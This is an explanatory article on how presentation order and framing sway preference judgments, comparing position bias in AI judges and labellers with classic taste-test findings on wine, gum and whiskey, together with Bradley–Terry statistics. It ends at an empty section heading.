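# Presentation effects in AI preference judgments and what sensory science recommends

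## What is a preference judgment, and how can presentation change it?

A preference judgment is a decision about which of two or more things is better, or which one the judge likes more. Food researchers have collected these judgments for over seventy years, usually by giving people two versions of a product and asking which they prefer. Developers of AI language models, the systems behind chatbots, now collect millions of them to train and rank the models. In both fields, the judgments depend partly on presentation effects, which are changes caused by how the options are shown rather than by what they are. For example, a judgment can change with which option came first or what the options were called in the question.

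In an AI preference judgment, a judge sees a prompt and two answers and says which answer is better. The judge may be a labeller, a person whose job is to make such judgments, or an AI judge, a language model instructed to compare the answers. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the task with the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100. One answer is just "5050", while the other works through the formula to reach the same result. Both are right, so no answer key can settle which is better, and most preference judgments are like this. A swap test can always be used to check the judge, by showing the same judge the same pair again in the opposite order. The answers have not changed, so a different winner must come from the order or from chance. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the winner changes.

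Researchers who use AI judges know about the problem and write their instructions to counter it. In *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), the researchers tell the model to be impartial, ignore the order of the answers, and reply with A, B or a third code for a tie, but they still shuffle the order. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) instead describes a forced choice, a question that allows no tie. The judge compares every pair in both orders, and the software records a tie only when the two verdicts contradict each other.

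### How verdicts become training data and rankings

A preference dataset is a list of prompts, each with a winning and a losing answer. The labels can come from paid annotators, subject experts or AI judges (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Developers commonly use the dataset to train a reward model to score winning answers higher than losing ones. They then train the language model, by trial and error, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Kuwata (2026), in *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization*, credits Christiano and colleagues with introducing this approach. Direct preference optimisation, the method Kuwata uses, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making winning answers more likely relative to losing ones.

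Either way, the training procedure receives a record of which answer won, but usually not where that answer appeared on the screen. If an answer won because it came first, the procedure still treats the win as evidence of quality. The same problem can occur without a stored dataset, when an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward during training. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) warns about judges whose scores on a benchmark are high in its original order but collapse when the order changes, because the reward they supply is partly for position.

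Leaderboards use the same kind of judgment. On the public website Arena, known until January 2026 as LMArena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous AI models and votes for one. The votes determine the models' ranking, and according to Arena's *How It Works*, the company also shares some of the feedback with model developers. By June 2026, Arena had counted more than 82 million votes.

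### A taste test

Sensory science uses the human senses to measure products, and relies on experimental design and statistics to do so. The people who judge the samples are called assessors. The field borrowed many of its methods from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that studies how the strength of a sensation depends on the physical stimulus.

An ordinary preference test looks much like a vote on Arena. In *Implicit and Explicit Consumer Perceptions of Cashews*, 80 consumers tried two supermarket brands of cashew and chose between them, following an international standard for paired comparisons. One brand won 52 to 28, and the researchers concluded that people clearly preferred it.

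Presentation order can affect a preference even when the items are identical. Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues, in *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, invited people in Ontario to taste local wines and name their favourite. Thirty-two of them tasted two glasses of the same wine, with about 25 seconds for each and a ten-second gap between them. About 70% preferred the first glass (the test statistic in the paper corresponds to 22 people against 10). This is an identical pair, a comparison of an item with itself, so no difference in the wine can explain the result. Thirty-two people is a small group, but separate groups that tasted three, four or five glasses also preferred the first to the second and third.

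A 70% share is larger than the 65% that decided the cashew test. If all 80 consumers had eaten the winning brand first, a bias as strong as the one in the wine experiment could have produced the entire result, even if the two bags held identical nuts. Sensory scientists therefore vary the serving order.

### Position, carryover and framing

The wine drinkers showed position bias, a tendency to favour one slot within a single comparison, whether first or second, left or right. AI judges differ widely in this bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated almost no order bias in the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a strong lean towards the second answer in Claude-Haiku-4.5.

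A carryover effect is the influence of an earlier item or verdict on a later judgment. It needs a sequence, whereas position bias can appear in a single comparison. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, quotes two food researchers, Harrison and Elder, on an example they had seen repeatedly. Two samples got very different average scores when tasters tried them on their own, but the gap shrank when a third, better sample was added. If the better sample comes first, it influences the scores of the other two, although neither of them has changed. Panels try to spread this influence evenly. In *Characterization of Enriched Meat-Based Pâté Manufactured with Oleogels as Fat Substitutes*, for instance, each of the 13 tasters received the pâtés in a different arrangement. The setting may matter too. *Effects of Test Location and Sample Number on the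 Liking Ratings* reports that serving order considerably affected ratings of almond drinks and vegan ramen in a laboratory, but had no effect when people tested the same products at home.

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by the wording of the question, a label, the rating scale or a claim that accompanies the options. Masset and Raub (2023), in *The impact of wine tasters’ expectations on wine quality ratings and willingness-to-pay*, served hospitality students the same red wine three times, from a plain decanter, from the bottle of a 40-euro Ghemme and from the bottle of a 150-euro Barolo. The students rated the two pours from labelled bottles much higher. Everyone tasted the decanter pour first and the Barolo pour last, so some of the rise could be an order effect. Framing can also affect language models. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026)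 describes tests on mathematical comparison problems in which including "more" or "less" in a logically equivalent question biased the models' answers towards that word.

### Two models of paired comparison

Verdicts on single pairs do not yet make a ranking. For that, statisticians assume that every item has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores determines how often one item beats the other. The version that AI developers use most is the Bradley–Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 while working on taste tests at an agricultural research station in Virginia, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had reached the same formula in 1929. In the notation of Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, item *i* has a score $u_i$, and

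$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}$$

The odds of a win are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. Under the formula, the logarithm of the odds equals $u_i-u_j$. Equal scores give each item a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring item a 73% chance, and an item that wins 60% of the time has a score about 0.41 higher than its opponent's.

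The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927. In his model, each item produces a sensation whose strength varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell-shaped normal curve around the item's average, and the person chooses whichever item feels stronger at that moment. The item with the lower average therefore wins sometimes, and more often when the two averages are close. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) shows that the two models share one formula and differ only in the curve that turns a score gap into a probability. Thurstone's model uses the normal curve, and Bradley and Terry's uses the logistic curve, which has nearly the same shape. The paper's running example is a survey of 303 students in Vienna who compared six universities for a term abroad. Thurstone's model gives London a score of 0.98 and Paris 0.56, which implies that London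 wins 66% of the time. In the raw data, 186 students chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference, so splitting the undecided evenly also gives London 66%.

These scores are only relative. Adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction, and two people can make the same judgments even if one likes every option and the other dislikes them all.

In a reward model, the score $u$ is a function of the prompt and the answer, and training fits that function to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. On a leaderboard, the items being scored are the AI models themselves. Arena says it uses Bradley–Terry for its leaderboard because the method has a long record with pairwise data, is quick to compute, and is easy to extend.

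The basic formula has no term for position, so it gives item *i* the same chance of winning whether it comes first or second. Sensory statisticians had noticed this by 1953, when Bradley's paper recommended a method by Henry Scheffé that allows for serving order. *DIAL* (2026) traces the extension that adds an order term, a parameter for the advantage of coming first, to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977.

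### A worked example

Suppose that many labellers each have to choose between answers X and Y to the same prompt. When X comes first, 75% of them choose it, but the share falls to 45% when X comes second.

| Order | X wins | Y wins | First slot wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| X first | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Y first | 45% | 55% | 55% |
| Each order half the time | 60% | 40% | 65% |

Suppose two teams with equally careful labellers compare the same answers, X and Y. The team that always puts X first will report that X wins easily, with 75%, while the team that always puts Y first will report that X narrowly loses, with 45%. A third team uses counterbalancing, showing each answer equally often in each position, and reports 60%.

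The last column measures position bias. Under counterbalancing, any quality advantage X has helps the first slot in half of the showings and hurts it in the other half. Without position bias, the first slot would therefore win exactly 50% of the time, however good X was, but here it wins 65%. X's 60% win rate is an average over the two orders, and a judge with no position bias might choose X slightly more or less often, depending on how position and quality combine.

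Real cases can be more extreme. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the same paper. Kirin had trained a small network to predict which of two replies a person preferred, based on a language model's internal activity. The earlier version reported about 95% accuracy, but the preferred reply always came first in that test. With the order reversed, accuracy fell to 19.2%. The network favoured the first reply in both orders for 75.8% of the 8,552 pairs. When Kirin picked winners using scores averaged over both orders, which cancels any constant advantage for the first position, accuracy was 64.7%. The network had learned something about preference, but far less than the first test suggested.

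### Bias and noise

Judges also contradict themselves at random. A labeller who sees a close pair twice in the same order may pick X the first time and Y the second. These errors have no consistent direction, so they average out over many labels, but position bias does not when the order is fixed. With 10,000 labels, the team that always shows X first would get its 75% with a standard error of less than half a percentage point, but that figure would still be 15 points above the counterbalanced one.

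Consistency is therefore weak evidence of good judgment. A judge that always picks the first slot returns the same verdict every time it sees the same pair in the same order, but its verdicts carry no information about the answers. In a swap test, its flip rate is 100%. A judge that tosses a coin is equally uninformative, but its verdicts on the same pair differ about half the time, whether or not the answers are swapped.

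Shi and colleagues measured the two properties separately. Repetition stability is the share of repeated trials that agree with the judge's most frequent verdict, and position consistency is the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same when the two responses switch places. On a set of software development tasks, Claude-3-Haiku, a small model from 2024, had a stability of 0.90 and a consistency of only 0.23. Most of its repeated verdicts reflected a preference for the second position. The stability score makes judges look a little more reliable than they are, because random guessing among three possible verdicts over three trials would score about 0.63.

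A flip rate on its own mixes bias with noise. In the worked example, X and Y now stand for two AI models that each answer 100 prompts. In one case, the judge always gives the same verdict when it sees a pair in the same order. X wins 45 pairs in both orders, Y wins 25 in both orders, and whichever answer is shown first wins the remaining 30, so the flip rate is 30%. In the other case, all 100 pairs are equally close and each verdict is random, with X having a 75% chance of winning when shown first and a 45% chance when shown second. The expected flip rate is then 52.5%. Every figure in the table is the same in both cases, and the only way to distinguish them is to show the judge the same pairs repeatedly without changing the order.

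## How strongly does answer order sway AI judges?

Answer order barely affects the verdicts of some AI judges but decides most close calls for others. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent results. The researchers swapped the order of the answers in 439 pairs. For five language models from 2026, swapping changed at most 6 more verdicts per 100 than asking again in the same order did. For two older models used as judges in 2024, it changed 21 and 37 more per 100. Other work from 2026 reports much larger effects, partly because researchers count different things.

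### Several ways to count the same verdicts

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders and never declares a tie. It picks the same answer both times on 70 pairs, whichever answer is shown second on 24, and whichever is shown first on the other 6.

The flip rate is 30%, so the position consistency is 0.70. Neither number measures which slot the judge favors. Both would be unchanged if the 30 flips had split 15 to each slot, leaving neither with an overall advantage.

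Many researchers capture direction by reporting the first slot's share of all verdicts minus 0.5. Here the first slot wins 82 of 200 verdicts, or 41%, so the result is −0.09, though papers often drop the sign. This measure has the opposite weakness, because flips in opposite directions cancel. A judge that favours the first slot on code and the second on essays could score zero. The scale is also easy to misread, because the result would be only 0.15 even if all 30 flips had gone to the first slot.

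Shi and colleagues proposed a third measure, preference fairness, for which zero is the fair value. Let $p$ be the number of pairs on which the judge leans towards the first slot and $r$ the number on which it leans towards the second. Their raw score multiplies each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs:

$$r\cdot\frac{r}{r+p}-p\cdot\frac{p}{r+p}=\frac{r^2-p^2}{r+p}=r-p$$

The formula therefore reduces to a difference. They then rescale it to run from −1, for a judge that always picks the first slot, to +1, for one that always picks the second. In the example, the score is (24 − 6)/100, or 0.18. Without ties, the score is exactly twice the first-slot figure with the sign reversed. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in this score too.

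The meaning of "flip rate" varies between papers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses it for the share of 50 repeated trials that go against a judge's most frequent verdict on a question. Its average of 13.6% is therefore not comparable with the result of a swap test.

### Early findings

Researchers noticed position bias as soon as they began using language models as judges. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations that became a standard test for AI judges. They found that GPT-4 agreed well with people overall, but that judges preferred some answers because of their position. According to *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, by Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, Peiyi Wang and colleagues observed in the same year that GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and GPT-3.5 the second, whatever the instructions.

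Shi and colleagues then made the first broad survey, with 15 judges, 22 tasks and over 150,000 judgments. The tasks came from MT-Bench and DevBench, a software development benchmark. For MT-Bench, 30 models answered 80 questions, and the judges compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Position consistency on MT-Bench ranged from 0.57 for Claude-3-Haiku and Gemini-1.0-pro to 0.82 for GPT-4 and Claude-3.5-Sonnet, so between 18% and 43% of verdicts changed with the order. Chance alone could not account for these changes, because most judges repeated their verdicts reliably, with a repetition stability above 0.85.

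The presence of bias was more consistent than its direction. Claude-3.5-Sonnet was almost neutral on MT-Bench, with a preference fairness of 0.01, but leaned clearly towards the second slot on DevBench, at 0.22. GPT-4 was also nearly neutral on MT-Bench but leaned towards the first slot on DevBench. Averaging each judge's scores over both benchmarks would have hidden much of this variation. The length of the questions and answers had very little to do with position consistency.

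Adding a third answer lowered GPT-4o's consistency from 0.76 to 0.68 and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 0.70 to 0.34. Part of the drop is inevitable, since the judge had to name the same winner in three orders instead of two.

### Order matters most when the answers are close

Shi and colleagues found that judges were least consistent when the two answers were similar in quality. They plotted position consistency against each model's win rate, and consistency dipped at win rates near 50%, where the two models were evenly matched.

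Some of this pattern comes from how they measured quality, however. They counted every inconsistent pair as half a win for each side, so the measured gap between two models shrinks as the judge flips more often. A judge that always picks the first slot would give each model a win rate of exactly 50%, even if one wrote far better answers.

Two later experiments avoid the problem by controlling the difficulty in advance. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 650 questions, each with two sets of six answers. The easy set came from six models of very different ability, and the hard set came entirely from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each judge compared all 15 pairs in each set in both orders. All thirteen judges were less consistent on the hard set. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent, gave inconsistent verdicts on 7.2% of the easy pairs and 25.0%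 of the hard ones, and GPT-5-Chat did so on 14.3% and 43.6%. The writing style of Gemini 2.5 Flash does not seem to explain the difference. When the researchers replaced its answers with ones from a Qwen model and retested one judge, the rate only moved from 38.8% to 38.6%. These raw flip rates include ordinary noise as well as position bias, because each judge ran at its default randomness setting.

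Labruna and colleagues gave five models 7,609 Italian reading-comprehension questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, and showed the answers in both orders. The models had almost no position bias when they were given the passage containing the solution, and more when they weren't. The bias was larger still in a third version, in which both options were unrelated to the question. Because the options were identical in the first two versions, the comparison shows that whether a pair is "close" depends on the judge and the information it has.

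### Twenty-one judges in spring 2026

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) covers the largest set of judges, with 21 models from nine providers tested in March and April 2026. It measured position bias on the 2,391 human-labelled comparisons of MT-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least biased judge, at 0.002, and Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was the most biased, at 0.192. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004. GPT-5.4, one of the newest models in the test, scored 0.083, the fourth-highest value.

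The paper defines these numbers as the distance of the first slot's share from 0.5, but they look about twice as large as that definition allows. Unless there are many ties, the distance cannot exceed half the flip rate, as the 100-pair example shows. But Qwen 3 8B has a bias of 0.192 and, in separate runs on the same benchmark, a flip rate of 0.189. If the published scale is doubled, Qwen's favoured slot won about 60% of the verdicts, not 69%. The judges' ranking would not change.

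Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested for repeatability, scoring 0.992 out of 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash came next, at 0.988, and had the second-largest position bias, 0.125. A developer who chose the top two judges on repeatability alone would have picked the two with the most position bias.

GPT-5.4-mini had a bias of only 0.013, far below that of the full GPT-5.4, but its verdict changed on more pairs (13.7% versus 11.4%). Its flips went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so it would give neither slot much of an advantage on average. However, it is less dependable than the larger model on any single pair.

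### Separating order from chance

Lukassen and colleagues remove ordinary noise from the flip rate by subtracting the share of verdicts that change on a plain repetition. They sent each original prompt twice and the swapped version once, with the better answer first in half of the original prompts. The consistency rate, CR, is the share of verdicts that stayed the same when they repeated the original prompt. The robustness rate, RR, is the share that stayed the same after the swap. The difference is what they call the excess:

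$$E=(1-RR)-(1-CR)=CR-RR$$

Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, changed its verdict on about 15% of pairs after the answer order was swapped and on about 9% after the same order was repeated, a difference of 6 percentage points.

When a judge has only two options, the excess can understate the effect of order, because chance can reverse a change that the swap caused. Suppose the swap alone would change 20 verdicts in 100, and chance independently changes 10 in 100. Chance undoes 2 of the 20 changes and adds 8 among the other 80 verdicts, so the researcher sees 26 changes, subtracts 10, and reports an excess of 16. In general, a true effect $q$ appears as $q(2CR-1)$. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the correction is small and would raise the estimate from 6 to about 7.

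| Judge | Verdicts changed by the swap beyond chance, per 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37 | 32 to 42 |
| GPT-4o | 21 | 17 to 25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 2 to 10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | 2 to 9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | −1 to 3 |

Lukassen and colleagues call a result a bias only when the whole interval lies above 5. None of the five 2026 models in the table meets this standard, although the intervals for Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 are compatible with a modest bias. An excess of 6 is small, but if all of those flips favoured the first slot, a model whose answers always came first would gain about 3 percentage points over its counterbalanced win rate, which could decide a contest between two nearly equal models. The improvement is specific to order, and the same 2026 judges still reacted strongly to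 emotional tone and invented citations.

The paper's main subject is a newer kind of judge, the typed decision model. It returns a probability for each permitted answer in one step and writes no text, which makes it much faster and cheaper. All eight models the researchers tested had a position bias, with an excess between 8 and 24, even though every prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. Three of them also returned the first option whenever their probabilities were exactly equal. The researchers excluded those results because they reflected a software default rather than a preference.

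### A strong lean on summaries

The *BayesJudge* experiments, also from October 2026, produced the most lopsided result. Three models compared summaries of the same source text in both orders, with their randomness setting at zero. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose the second slot both times for 794 of these pairs and the first slot both times for only one. GPT-4o-mini had 329 order-dependent pairs, and chose the second slot both times for 273 and the first for 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142, with 68 favouring the second slot and 38 the first. In the remaining order-dependent pairs, the judge did not choose the same slot both times, such as when it declared a tie in only one order.

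The researchers also estimated how strongly each judge favors one position, using a statistical model that separates the effect of order from that of quality. Their estimates imply that, when two summaries are equally good and the judge does not declare a tie, Claude Haiku 4.5 picks the second about 99% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 76%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 55%.

### Why the results differ

Norman and colleagues also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, and its results on MT-Bench were unremarkable, with a bias of 0.041 and a flip rate of 12.3%. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the material or the procedure. The summaries may have been harder to tell apart than MT-Bench answers, and the *BayesJudge* prompt allowed only a single-letter reply. Neither team varied these conditions separately, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

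GPT-4o-mini appears in even more of these experiments, and its flip rate depends heavily on the pairs.

| Pairs that GPT-4o-mini judged | Verdict changed after the swap |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) | 12.7% |
| Answers from six different models (Feng and colleagues) | 16.4% |
| JudgeBench (Norman and colleagues) | 38.0% |
| Answers all from one model (Feng and colleagues) | 50.2% |

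The two teams used different randomness settings, but each found a rise of about threefold within its own setup. The direction of this model's bias also varied. It favoured the second slot on summaries, but the first in Yagubyan's small study of 29 general questions, where the first slot won most of the 50 trials on 21 questions. With GPT-4.1-mini, the first slot won most trials on 17 of the 29, which could easily be due to chance.

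JudgeBench, in the table above, has 350 questions in areas such as mathematics and coding, with labels for which answer is objectively correct. The results again show that difficulty depends on the judge. For Llama 3.3 70B, which agreed with the correct labels only slightly more often than chance, the flip rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench. For Claude Opus 4.6, which was nearly always right, it fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. A judge that can solve the problem has a clear reason to prefer one answer, so the order has little effect on its choice.

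Larger models generally do better, perhaps for the same reason. The contrast between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Norman and colleagues' results fits this pattern, as does the poor performance of Qwen 3 8B. But size doesn't reliably predict consistency. On Feng and colleagues' hard pairs, the very small Qwen3-4B contradicted itself less often than GPT-5-Chat (38.8% versus 43.6%).

Reasoning before the verdict might also reduce the bias, but the evidence is mixed. Norman and colleagues predicted that three models designed for reasoning, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, would score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. However, they had switched off or limited the newer models' built-in reasoning wherever they could, to compare all judges on equal terms, so this was hardly a test of whether reasoning helps. Feng and colleagues tested this more directly by running one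 model, gpt-oss-120b, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Its consistency improved only slightly with more effort.

In the experiment by Lukassen and colleagues, every language model wrote a short explanation before its verdict, while the typed decision models wrote none and were more biased. Writing an explanation is not enough to prevent the bias, because GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo also wrote one and had an excess of 21 and 37. The closest comparison is between Qwen3.8-27B, which had an excess of 6, and two typed decision models that developers made from it, Perplexity Decider and Clef, which had 8 and 14. The conversion removed the explanation but also changed the training, the form of the question and how the verdict was read out, so the researchers say they cannot tell which of these changes brought the bias back.

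### Possible causes inside the model

A judge that seems to prefer the first answer may actually prefer the label A. In most of these experiments, researchers labeled the first answer A and the second B, and kept the labels in place when they swapped the answers, so an ordinary swap test cannot distinguish the two preferences. To separate them, researchers have to vary the labels independently of position, for instance by sometimes labeling the first answer B, and check whether the verdicts follow the label or the position.

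Chujie Zheng and colleagues studied whether models answering multiple-choice questions favor certain positions or certain letters. According to Labruna and colleagues, Zheng's team concluded that a preference for particular letters was the main source of inconsistency and that position mattered less. It is uncertain whether this also applies to comparing two long answers. Labruna and colleagues argue that position matters a great deal when the judge is unsure, but their experiment does not settle the question. The first answer was always "Option 1", so a preference for the number 1 would have produced the same verdicts.

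Another proposed cause is the way language models process text. Most use a mechanism called attention, which lets the model draw only on earlier text as it processes each word. The model can therefore draw on the first answer while processing the second, but not the reverse. The second answer is also closer to the verdict. Given these differences, it would be surprising if order had no effect.

This asymmetry does not explain why the direction varies. GPT-4o-mini favoured one slot on summaries and the other on general questions, although its architecture was the same in both. Among the typed decision models, four of the five built on Qwen models favoured the second slot on average and one had no net preference, while Solar Decide and D1, which come from other developers, favoured the first. This suggests that a model's training helps to set the direction, though eight models are too few to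 establish it. Researchers could test the attention explanation directly by changing how a model attends to the two answers and checking whether the bias disappears. Shi and colleagues point out that corrections of this kind require access to the model's internals, which outside researchers do not have for closed models.

Labruna and colleagues offer a third explanation, that models fall back on position as a rule of thumb when they have no better reason to choose. The stronger effect of order on closely matched answers seems to support this, but a small, constant bias would also decide many close pairs and hardly any clear ones. Suppose that order always adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the first answer. If the judge would otherwise give that answer a 50% chance, the bias raises it to 62%. If the judge would otherwise give it 95%, the bias raises it only to 97%.

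Data from the typed decision models fit this simpler account. Lukassen and colleagues pooled most of their tests, including the swap, and found that 30% of verdicts changed when the model had originally given its choice a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% when that probability was above 0.9.

Some contradictions may come mostly from shifting criteria rather than position. Feng and colleagues suspected that judges apply different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question. When they had the judge write its criteria once for each question and use them for every pair, inconsistency between the two orders fell by 16.1%. Most of the inconsistency remained, but the drop suggests that shifting criteria cause some of the flips.

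## How strongly does order sway people, in tasting and in labelling?

Order sways people too, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the task. *Effect of product branding, age and sex of rater* (Hunt, 1993) analysed a test in which 8,000 American shoppers each compared two chewing gums, and 60.8% preferred the gum they chewed first. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) found that experienced judges at Microsoft who compared two pages of search results chose the left-hand page only slightly more often than the right-hand one. Labellers of AI answers seem closer to the Microsoft judges than to the shoppers, though few researchers have tested whether labellers' choices change when the answers are swapped.

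### The time-order error

In 1860 Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, observed that when people lift two weights one after the other, the order affects which one they judge heavier. Psychologists call this a time-order error, a systematic tendency to judge one of two equal stimuli as greater when they come one after the other. According to *A perceptual glitch in serial perception generates temporal distortions*, researchers have found the error in hearing, vision and taste.

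*Internal reference updating in visual duration discrimination* explains how to measure the effect of order. A person compares a standard interval of, say, 500 milliseconds with others between 300 and 700, and says each time which lasted longer. The researcher looks for the comparison duration that the person calls longer than the standard half the time. If the standard always comes first and that duration is 520 milliseconds, the second interval must last 20 milliseconds longer to seem equal. This difference is called the constant error, and it measures bias. Noise is measured separately, by how gradually the person's answers change as the comparison interval gets longer.

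The direction of the error varies. Hunt's review of earlier work describes one experiment in which people tended to judge the first of two tones longer, and another in which they more often chose the second. In the second experiment, a longer pause between the tones reversed the bias, and telling people how well they were doing removed it.

Åke Hellström, a psychologist who reviewed the research in 1985, has a model that can explain such reversals. As Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer (2020) describe it in *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination*, people compare two blends, each made of a stimulus and an internal reference level. In a simplified form with a single reference level $r$, sensations $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$, and weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the felt difference is

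$$d=[w_1\psi_1+(1-w_1)r]-[w_2\psi_2+(1-w_2)r]$$

When both stimuli have the same strength $\psi$, this becomes $(w_1-w_2)(\psi-r)$. Suppose the reference level is 6 and the weights are 0.7 for the first stimulus and 0.9 for the second. Two strong stimuli, each of strength 10, then feel like 8.8 and 9.6, so the second seems stronger. Two weak stimuli, each of strength 2, feel like 3.2 and 2.4, so the first seems stronger.

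Fading memory could explain why the first stimulus gets less weight. Some psychologists describe the memory of it as drifting towards the average of what the person has recently experienced. However, *The influence of prior experience and expected timing on vibrotactile discrimination* points out that there is no direct evidence of this drift. People might instead remember the stimulus properly on some trials and substitute the average on others.

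Hellström and colleagues also distinguish errors of perception from biases of judgment, such as a habit of answering "the first" when unsure. In AI labelling, the labeller can usually reread both answers, so fading memory should matter less than in a taste test, but such a habit can still affect the verdict.

### How often the first product wins

The gum data came from a 1989 commercial test in ten shopping malls. Each person chewed one gum for 12 minutes, drank some water, waited six minutes and chewed another. They then answered 16 questions about the pair. The organisers balanced the serving order across 18 pairs of gums, so differences in quality cannot explain the first gum's 60.8% share. Between two equally good gums, that share corresponds to a Bradley–Terry advantage of about 0.44 for coming first.

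Half the shoppers saw the brand names, and 58.2% of them preferred the first gum, compared with 63.4% of those who tasted blind. Hunt had predicted this difference, on the theory that order matters most when people find it hard to tell products apart. Women chose the first gum more often than men did (62.6% compared with 58.1%). Hunt had expected the opposite, based on the same theory, because women do better in some tests of taste and smell.

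The table shows how often people chose the first gum on nine of the questions, leaving out those who had no preference.

| Question | All ages | 12–17 | 18–34 | 35–55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better aroma | 64.1% | 61.3% | 65.0% | 64.1% |
| Liked better overall | 60.8% | 58.0% | 60.9% | 61.7% |
| Cooled the mouth more | 60.7% | 57.4% | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| Longer-lasting taste | 60.4% | 57.1% | 60.8% | 61.2% |
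| Better flavour | 60.1% | 56.1% | 59.8% | 62.0% |
| Stronger flavour | 55.8% | 49.6% | 56.2% | 57.7% |
| Softer | 54.0% | 53.7% | 54.9% | 53.0% |
| Sweeter | 53.8% | 49.3% | 53.8% | 55.5% |
| Sticks more to teeth | 44.5% | 42.3% | 43.9% | 46.2% |

Teenagers were less likely than adults to choose the first gum on seven of the 16 questions, including flavour strength and sweetness. The age difference in overall preference was small enough to be due to chance.

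The type of question made a bigger difference. On 11 of the 12 questions that named something good, such as a cool mouth or a lasting taste, the first gum's share of choices was about ten points above an even split. On the twelfth, which gum moistened the mouth better, it was only six points above. It was also only four to six points above on strength, softness and sweetness, where more is not always better. On stickiness, which nobody wants, people picked the second gum more often. Hunt had expected a different pattern, with more bias on questions about liking than on questions about sensations.

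A pure time-order error does not fit this pattern well. If the first gum had produced stronger sensations, it should have seemed stickier too. More likely, people liked the first gum better and answered the other questions to match. Hunt acknowledges that this could have happened, because the overall preference question came first. The stickiness result is less certain than the others, since 47% of people reported no difference.

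### When the second product wins

Other product tests have given less consistent results. Hunt cites six tests of cakes and breakfast cereal in which two-thirds of people chose the first product, but also 15 tests of experimental foods with no order bias. Penny and colleagues published the largest collection in the review, covering 463 paired tests, in 1972. They counted a product as ahead if its position gave it a lead of at least two percentage points.

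| Tests | First ahead | Neither | Second ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food (247) | 60 | 72 | 115 |
| Household products and toiletries (216) | 85 | 81 | 50 |
| All (463) | 145 | 153 | 165 |

Food tests leaned towards the second product and the other tests towards the first. The bottom row pools them, which hides both effects and makes the result look like chance. Penny and colleagues did not report how many people took part in each test, but with 200 people, chance would typically move the first product's share by three or four points. Chance should also favour each position about equally often, and the separate rows are too lopsided for that.

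Order also sways people more when the products are similar. In 1956 Mitchell tested four pairs of whiskeys, ranging from very different to identical. The bias towards the first glass was negligible for the most different pair and grew as the whiskeys became more alike. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported the same pattern when GPT-4 was the judge.

Mitchell thought the second whiskey reinforced a trace that the first had left in the nervous system. This made it taste more intense, he thought, and therefore less pleasant. To test this, he gave half of another group an extra whiskey before the pair, and the bias disappeared in that half. Hunt objects that the theory does not clearly predict this result. If each glass strengthens the trace, the last one should still be the least pleasant. A simpler possibility is that the first sample of a session gets an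 advantage, which went to the extra whiskey instead of to either of the pair.

Rating studies give some support to the idea that people favour what they try earlier. In a 1964 study, people rated four meats on a nine-point scale and gave higher scores to the samples they tasted earlier. A 1970 study with four to 12 foods per session found lower ratings in the second half. Tired taste buds cannot fully explain these results, because a similar order effect appeared with stockings. In 1958, Greenberg reported on 516 factory workers who wore one pair until it wore out, rated it, and then did the same with another. They rated the first pair better on most qualities but showed no order bias when asked which they would rather buy.

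### Gaps between slots in AI preference data

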